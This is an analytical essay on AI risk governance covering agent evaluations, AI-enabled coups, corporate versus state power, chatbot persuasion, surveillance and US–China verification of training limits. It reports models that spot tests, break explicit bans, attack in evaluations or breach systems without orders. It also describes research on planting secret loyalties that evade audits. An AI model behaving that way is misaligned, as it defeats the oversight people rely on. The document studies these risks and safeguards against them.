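To distinguish better alignment from test-spotting, researchers need attack rates for runs in which the model did not suspect a test. They could build scenarios from records of real work, or try to suppress the model's internal signs of suspicion and see whether its behaviour changes. If the newer Claude models still almost never attacked, the case that their alignment has improved would be much stronger. If their attack rate rose towards that of Mythos 5, most of the apparent progress would be due to test-spotting. Developers could also let outsiders check how often agents exceed their instructions in ordinary use. Anthropic has made a useful start by giving METR wide access to investigate its four incidents.

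A military buyer could run its own version of this test. It would put systems inside an exercise network, explicitly order the agent not to touch them, give it a mission it can't complete without doing so, and count how often it disobeys. About 3,000 runs without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below one in a thousand. If each run cost $168, as each solution did for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the test would cost roughly $500,000, a small sum for an armed force. It would be harder to make the exercise realistic enough that the model couldn't distinguish it from war.

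## Taking political power with AI

An AI system that does exactly what its holder wants is still dangerous if the holder wants to overthrow a government or abolish elections. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, defines power as the ability to get the outcomes one favours, even when others resist, a definition adapted from the German sociologist Max Weber.

Under one definition, a concentration of power is extreme if AI lets one person or a small group acquire it, they use it to severely disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that only earned enormous profits from AI would not meet this definition, and neither would a junta that fell after a month. Entrenchment is the hardest part to show. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone doesn't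 establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

### Why rulers need other people

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, and some commanders did not carry out what they later described as orders to drag legislators out. This gave 190 members time to get inside and vote unanimously against martial law, which Yoon lifted about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it credited the vote partly to the soldiers' half-hearted obedience.

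Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers have to be willing to shoot, officials have to process the orders, and enough people have to keep working to pay for the government. Even a dictator needs generals and spy chiefs, any of whom might stage a coup. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, their refusal would no longer stop a ruler, and a general strike would achieve little.

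AI would also reduce the number of people who have to know about a plot. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of exposing it, a plot that needs 1,000 people will almost certainly leak. One that needs 200 has a 13% chance of staying secret, and one that needs 20 has an 82% chance. Targeting teams that use Maven are already far smaller than before, though they still depend on pilots and ground crews.

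Soldiers watch one another when deciding whether to obey, so one prominent refusal can set off many more. Copies of an AI model behave much more alike than soldiers do. If the model accepts an illegal order, probably nearly every copy will carry it out, and if its training makes it refuse reliably, the people trying to seize power may have no force at all. A country that automates its army therefore depends heavily on how a few models behave.

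Stead and Hobbs also suggest two reasons such a regime might last, though no regime has yet lasted for either. Dictatorships often fall when the ruler dies or a stronger rival appears, but values built into AI systems could outlive the ruler, and a lead that kept growing could shut out rivals.

### Three routes to a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy.

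A leader could openly have AI systems built to obey them personally. A head of state is best placed to do this because the armed forces and civil service already follow their orders. The systems would have to do enough of the work of soldiers, police and officials that the leader no longer needed people's cooperation, and they would have to be in service before anyone could stop the plan. Davidson and colleagues fear that military competition will rush such systems into use. The main safeguards are building military AI that refuses illegal orders and ensuring that no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup. Legislators could discover the systems' loyalty to the leader by reading their specifications, but they might not dare to oppose a president who controls their party.

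Someone could also make a model secretly loyal to them while it appears to serve everyone. A developer's chief executive, a few senior engineers, or a foreign intelligence service that had broken into the company could attempt this. They would need to influence the training without the rest of the company noticing, and the loyalty would have to survive testing and last until the army or the government adopted the model. If AI systems build their own successors, a secretly loyal model might build the same loyalty into them.

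Insiders have already tampered with a public model. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. Users noticed at once because the change was clumsy. A careful plotter would make a model that behaved normally until the plotter needed its help. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a secret loyalty in small models and found that testing the models from outside mostly missed it, whereas checking the training data revealed it. Auditors therefore need a developer's training records as well as access to the finished model.

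The remaining route is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. The leaders of an AI company could keep their best model to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons, and officials in charge of a secret government project could do the same. Either group would need a large lead over rivals, plenty of chips, and time to turn plans into physical force. Giving the same capabilities to other bodies, such as legislatures and rival developers, would remove the advantage. Outsiders don't know how far apart the leading companies' internal models are.

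The routes can also be combined. For example, a chief executive could use a much stronger private model to plant a hidden loyalty in the model that the army buys.

### Whether a company could overpower a state

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that the leading AI company might become more powerful than governments. The argument has roughly four premises:

1. Police, armies and businesses will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against other people's AI.
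2. Once AI greatly accelerates AI research, a company a few months ahead may soon have vastly more powerful systems than its competitors.
3. No other AI could then protect the state from that company's AI, so the state would have to rely on the company itself for protection.
4. The company could make its AI loyal to its own values or its chief executive instead of the official chain of command.

An AI company could control the state from within. Alternatively, it might keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten even the US military.

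The first premise is already partly true of hacking, where companies use Mythos to find flaws before attackers do. The second depends on whether AI research accelerates as sharply as Cotra fears. Even if both hold, the company still needs buildings, suppliers and staff, which gives the state several ways to stop it.

Most AI companies depend heavily on others for chips. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, so OpenAI or Anthropic would need its cloud providers' help to defy a government. Google is less exposed because it designs its own chips and owns its data centres, but it still relies on outside factories to make the chips. Cutting off new chips works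 slowly, however, because installed chips keep running for years.

A state can shut down an AI data centre at once by cutting its electricity. A large one can draw a gigawatt, about as much as 800,000 American homes, and is too big to hide. Some have their own gas turbines, but these usually need a pipeline that the state can close. Courts can also freeze the company's bank accounts, and police can arrest its managers. Or the company may simply obey, as Anthropic did with the June export order.

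These powers are useful only if officials notice the danger in time and can act without doing too much damage to the country. If hospitals, banks and the army all ran on one company's AI, switching it off could hurt the country more than the company. But that dependence would take years to develop, and a government could prevent it by using several suppliers. The company's other option, developing weapons in secret, would require factories and tests, which are hard to hide.

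At present, a company that openly defied a united government would almost certainly lose. Cotra's argument becomes stronger if the company's systems improve so fast that officials have only weeks to respond, or if a hidden loyalty keeps officials from knowing they need to respond. It is strongest if the president is on the company's side, because the police would then protect the company. Linch, a reader who commented on the essay, thought partial or full nationalisation was more likely, with the executive branch, rather than a company, deciding in detail what frontier models should aim for.

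### Persuading voters

Two large studies published in December 2025 measured how much a conversation with a chatbot changes political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved them by almost 12 points compared with people who had no such conversation. A month after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

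The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and those that made the most were the least accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims checked were accurate. When the researchers told GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift people's views by about 16 points, or 26 points among those who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. A model told to make up evidence was no more persuasive, so lying didn't seem to help. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

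In the other study, 2,306 Americans talked before the 2024 election to a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, knowing that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). A co-author told Science in Poland that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. AFP's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about one person in 25 changed their voting intention in the United States, and about one in ten in similar experiments in Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai's commentary on both studies, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), puts the effect of ordinary political advertising on votes at less than one percentage point.

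Later experiments compared models with human persuaders. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) surveyed people on whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Chatbots raised support by 20 points, and a short video of a human advocate raised it by 14. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made a model write as briefly and slowly as a person and gave the debaters extra coaching.

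Models can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a short conversation with a model made people 13 to 20 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But this worked mostly on people who already sympathised, and signing a petition takes very little effort.

The biggest limitation of all these results is that the researchers paid participants. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm sent over 3 million texts during the 2026 midterm campaign and got about 35,000 conversations, a rate of 1.2%. If one in 25 of those people changed their vote, as in the American experiment, the texts would have changed 1,400 votes. If only a third of the effect lasted until election day, the total would have been fewer than 500. That could decide an extremely close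 race if all those voters lived in one place, but texts from the opposing campaign could offset the effect.

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have this problem, because voters come to it. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) describes a West Virginian who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Developers don't disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models select sources, so a slight political bias would be hard to spot in a single conversation. Researchers could probably detect it by asking the same questions about many candidates, unless the model gave biased answers only to certain users.

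Persuasive AI is widely available. In the 2025 experiments, a small open-weight model with extra training was as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. But only a few companies have an audience of hundreds of millions of people. This kind of influence could help someone win office, but the winner would still face courts, a legislature and another election. No experiment has tested whether a chatbot can persuade soldiers to fire on a crowd.

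### Watching citizens

Governments have used AI for surveillance longer than for persuasion. The best-documented case is in Xinjiang, a region of western China, where police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine checkpoint records, camera images and personal files. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the system's phone app in 2019 and found that it flagged people for behavior such as using too much electricity. According to a leaked official bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published that year, the platform picked out 24,412 people in part of the region during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and put 706 in criminal detention.

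Facial recognition cameras have helped police in Moscow find protesters. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases in 2023 and concluded that the cameras had played an important part in hundreds of arrests.

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced how six AI systems were developed and used in countries ranging from the United States to China. They found features that support authoritarian rule in both democracies and autocracies. Security and military bodies often run centralised systems without formal oversight. When many agencies and contractors share a system, each can blame another, so nobody is accountable.

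Language models could make it affordable for a government to read what everybody writes. Suppose a government collects 5,000 tokens of messages (nearly 4,000 words) a day from each of 100 million people. At 10 cents per million tokens, a plausible price for a cheap open-weight model, having the model read all of them would cost $50,000 a day. If human readers spent 15 minutes on each person's messages, the government would need about three million readers. The model would make many mistakes, but a government that wants to frighten people may not mind.

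Even so, surveillance is more likely to help a ruler stay in power, by finding opponents before they can organise, than to help anyone seize it. The Xinjiang platform produced lists of names, but police had to act on them. The researcher Adrian Zenz counted about 100,000 security jobs advertised in the region in one year. A faction outside government has no police to send, so it would gain much less from such a list.

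### Checks, and whom they strengthen

| Check | Main target | Who gains power | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Hidden loyalties | Whoever appoints the auditors | Auditors see only the finished model |
| Access shared across branches of government | Exclusive access | Legislatures and courts | They lack the staff to use it, or thieves get one of the copies |
| Military AI that follows the law | Openly loyal systems | Whoever interprets the law | A leader changes the law or declares an emergency |
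| Whistleblower protection | Hidden loyalties and secret projects | Staff | Too few people know, or they share the aim |
| Several competing developers | Exclusive access | Customers, above all the state | Developers race and cut back on safety |

Several of these checks restrain companies by strengthening the state. To find a hidden loyalty, auditors need access to the training data and the people who handle it. If all the auditors answer to the president, the president could use that access to demand a hidden loyalty to themselves, or to learn how to plant one. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing by several independent groups. Auditors who also reported to the legislature and the courts would be harder for the president to control.

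Having several good AI suppliers protects the country from a dominant company, but it also makes it easier for a government to find one that will do what it wants. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic partly because OpenAI was ready to take its place. Cotra adds that a tighter race leaves developers less time to make their systems safe.

Other checks give companies a say over the state. An unelected developer that decides which orders a military model refuses has some control over the army. Cotra proposes a legal requirement that models obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. This is better, but a president could declare an emergency and claim that almost anything was lawful. A short list of acts that military AI must always refuse, such as using force to stop a legislature from meeting, would be harder to get around.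 Congress would have to write the list, because under the D.C. Circuit's ruling the Pentagon might treat a developer that added such refusals itself as a supply chain risk. A model may still break an explicit ban, as Mythos 5 sometimes did, so a country should also keep people in posts where they can refuse such orders.

Cotra also proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it. This would end exclusive access but also put the strongest hacking models on the market before defenders were ready. Companies could instead give these models only to vetted bodies, such as a congressional watchdog, the courts' technical advisers and rival developers' safety teams, which would bring much of the benefit with less risk. Under either policy, an outsider would have to check that the company was not withholding a better model.

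Whistleblower protection shifts the least power between companies and the state, since staff on either side can use it. But the rules have to cover evidence that someone could use AI to take power. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which it defines mainly by deaths, injuries and financial damage. An engineer who found that a model secretly favoured the chief executive might not be protected until the model had caused harm.

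If a president and an AI company's chief executive work together, the government and the company will no longer check each other. The president could call off the auditors, and the company could supply loyal AI systems. The most useful protections are those that neither of them controls, such as access for the opposition in the legislature and a legal way for engineers and officers to report directly to it.

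## Agreements between states to limit the capability

Courts, auditors and legislators can restrain AI in their own country, but they have no authority over another country's models, so limiting those takes an agreement between states. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to keep talking about AI's dangers, but neither had accepted a published limit on what it builds. People who want such limits often point to nuclear weapons as a precedent, because rival states have managed to restrict them.

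### How far the nuclear comparison goes

A nuclear weapon needs material that is very hard to make. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope a bomb requires, and a state needs thousands of centrifuges to concentrate enough of it. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, because very few factories can make them. But unlike the uranium in a bomb, chips can be reused to train more models. Training methods also improve, so a limit on chips that is strict today will be loose in a few years.

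Large AI data centres use so much electricity that they are probably easier to find than uranium enrichment plants, one of which Iran built inside a mountain. However, a satellite can't tell whether a data centre is training a hacking model or answering customers' questions.

AI models differ most from missiles in how easily they can be copied. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's governments destroy nearly 2,700 missiles. A government that promised to delete an AI model could erase one copy in front of inspectors and keep another on a pocket-sized drive.

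Nuclear technology, like AI, has both civilian and military uses, but inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5%, while a weapon typically uses about 90%. Inspectors have no similar measurement for an AI model that can find software flaws for both engineers and intruders.

Private ownership is less of an obstacle to these agreements than it seems. Companies own most frontier models, whereas states own their warheads, but the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention already allows international inspectors to visit commercial chemical plants under rules that protect trade secrets.

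After 1945 it was clear what a nuclear weapon would do to a city, so negotiators could bargain over how many weapons each state could have. Governments can't easily trade away the advantage a frontier model gives them, because its military value is disputed and changes with each release, so they can't estimate what they would be giving up.

The nuclear record still shows that rivals can begin by agreeing on limits they can check, and on keeping a weapon from third parties, long before they trust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. That August they signed a ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. In 1968 they backed a treaty to stop other countries from getting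 the bomb, even though both went on building more.

### What states could limit

An agreement could cap the computing power used to train a single model, as MIRI's draft treaty would. A cap works before a dangerous model exists, but better training methods would weaken it. States could instead limit how many advanced chips each country holds, which would also restrict how many AI agents it can run at once. This limit would affect hospitals and banks as well as armies.

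Limits on deployment would leave developers free to train any model. States might agree, for example, that nobody may publish the weights of a model that can solve a cyber range as hard as Zero Energy. A breach would be easy to spot because anyone could download the model and test it, but by then the weights could not be recalled. A similar rule for models that stay inside a company or an intelligence agency would be much harder to check.

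States could also forbid particular military uses, such as letting AI order a nuclear launch or attacking the networks that control another country's nuclear forces. Such promises don't require anyone to give up a model, but they are hard to verify because the forbidden behaviour is in software. The same drone can be set to wait for a person's approval or to act without it, and an army could change that setting with an update after an inspection.

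### What inspectors could and couldn't see

How easily a training run can be hidden depends on its size. The table assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

| Operations in the training run | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (where MIRI's ban begins) | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
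| 10²⁵ (where Anthropic's proposed rules begin) | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

Spies could find the site in the bottom row from its power lines and cooling equipment, but the site in the top row could fit in an ordinary office building. No such method could detect the training of the small vision model that guides a drone, since one chip could train the example discussed earlier in about 50 minutes.

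A **chip register** would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Inspectors would pick serial numbers at random and check that those chips were there. If a share f of the registered chips is missing, checking n of them finds at least one gap with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If a country with a million registered chips secretly moved 10,000 of them, inspectors who checked 300 would have a 95% chance of noticing. If it moved only 290, enough for the smallest run in the table, they would have to check about 10,300 for the same chance. A register would also miss chips that a smuggler or a domestic factory never reported, which matters more as China builds up its own chip industry.

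**Data-centre inspection** could show what the chips are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data. Inspectors would choose an interval, rerun it on machines they trust, and check whether they got the same result. This could reveal a false account of a training run, but it wouldn't detect training at a site the inspectors don't know exists. Inspections would also bring foreigners close to model weights that a company wants to protect.

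With **on-chip reporting**, a secure component in each chip would sign a record of how many operations the chip had performed and how many other chips it was connected to. It could also give the chip's rough location. If a chip answers a signal within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres, because the signal can't travel faster than light. Older chips lack the component, and an owner with a good laboratory might disable it. The count of operations also wouldn't show whether the chip was being used to train a weapon or a translation program. The political obstacle may be larger than the technical one. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown features in a chip it sold in China, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

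Intelligence agencies can look for sites and purchases that a government has not declared. Whistleblowers can reveal what spies tend to miss, such as a better training method, though they may take years to come forward. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, but ran a vast secret programme. Britain learned much of what it knew about the programme from a scientist who defected in 1989.

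Together, these methods could probably expose a large new training project by a major power. They couldn't confirm that a country had given up a hacking ability it already had, because none of them can find weights that someone has already copied, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi and Trump met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Washington they established a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he also expected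 the two sides to exchange methods of testing models before release. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected international rules. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled* has "robust" instead of "globalist", which would mean he opposed strong rules of any kind. The next day, in Washington, he said the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. The two statements are compatible if Trump opposes rules from international bodies but not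 a deal with Xi.

Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA points out that no written statement from the meeting includes this. In China's account, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, though Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* observes that the account named no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz also asks whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation is enough, the Pentagon could comply without changing its rules, which already let a commander send out weapons that choose their own targets.

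The understanding is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

### Other governments' positions

China says it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, alongside talks with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Its official language about the danger has become much stronger. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion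 could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay shows that party officials are allowed to discuss the danger openly, but it doesn't commit China to slowing down.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

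Smaller groups have reached agreements faster by requiring less of their members. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* describes the Paris Call, a declaration signed on 9 November by six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines and no common risk limits. Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, so the declaration can at most set an example.

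Britain hopes to bring both into the same agreement through the G20, the group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham made the pledge in September, citing the small working groups the G20 formed after the 2008 financial crisis, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted leaders to agree a compact, but admitted that the world couldn't wait for their summit a year later, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports.

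IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists what Burnham wants global safeguards to include: human control, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. These are principles rather than limits, although AISI plans to propose technical standards that could make some of them testable. American support is uncertain. The United States stayed away from the 2025 G20 summit and declined to join its declaration, which covered AI, according to Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

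### Talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for 13 years, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. A group of government experts produced "elements for an instrument", a possible basis for a treaty, before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to give negotiators one year to turn these elements into a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

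In October, 163 states had voted in the UN General Assembly for negotiations, and only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea had voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Russia obstructed the talks and the United States opposed binding rules, while Ukraine was among the states willing to accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026).

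The conference ended on 21 November with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not settle whether it would be binding (CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). The majority could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s. This would probably produce a stronger text, but without the countries that build the most advanced weapons. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, and several of Russia's neighbours have left it since the invasion of Ukraine.

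### Whether rivals would bind themselves

One reason to doubt that the United States and China will agree to limits is that each may see more to gain from racing. Trump said in September that America led China by at least a year and would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A leader who believes this will think restraint helps the other side. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits that would keep it behind. Each side would also suspect the other of cheating, because a small hidden project could matter a great deal.

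The more a state would gain from cheating on an agreement, the higher the chance of getting caught must be to deter it. Let G be the state's gain from cheating unnoticed, L its loss if caught, and p the chance of getting caught. The state keeps its promise if pL is greater than (1 − p)G, which means p must exceed G/(G + L). If it would gain 100 by cheating on a training cap and lose 50 if caught, inspectors need to catch it more than two-thirds of the time. If it would gain only 10 by cheating on a lesser promise, with the same loss if caught, a chance of about one in six is enough. Sceptics are right that present methods may be too weak to enforce a training cap, but those methods could still be good enough for the lesser promise.

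States have also given up or restricted weapons they feared would spread. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because such weapons were cheap and might help weaker countries more than the United States. In 1995 members of the convention under which states now discuss autonomous weapons banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies used them widely. AI gives Washington and Beijing similar worries. Criminals use agents against both countries, and models have broken into real systems without orders. Bessent suggested the dialogue could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of hacking and biological weapons abilities to groups outside any government, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

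The precedents are weaker for frontier models, because governments would find it harder to give up a technology that also runs their economies and intelligence services than they did to give up biological weapons and blinding lasers. The Soviet Union's cheating on biological weapons also shows that states may break an agreement that has no inspections. The reply is convincing for agreements that keep hacking models away from criminals or AI out of nuclear launch decisions. It isn't yet convincing for a cap on training, unless both governments come to see the next model as a greater threat than the other country.

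### A first step that would count

A working channel for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other would be the best early evidence that they can cooperate on limits. VOA reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal. If an American agent did this to a Chinese hospital, Beijing might mistake it for an attack. Through the channel, the company would tell American officials, who would tell their Chinese counterparts which systems the agent had reached and how to shut it out. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents at home, then agree on a threshold for telling each other and assign technical staff.

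Even this may be slow. The two militaries have been working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, a much more familiar subject. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that disagreements within the US administration have delayed it.

Setting up the channel would prove little by itself. A government would show much more commitment by using it to report an embarrassing failure that the other had not discovered. The two could then try a small inspection, in which each would choose one commercial data centre, declare how many advanced chips it held, and let the other's inspectors check a random sample of serial numbers without accessing any model. If they can't agree to count chips in a building that runs ordinary chatbots, they are far from being able to enforce a limit on training.
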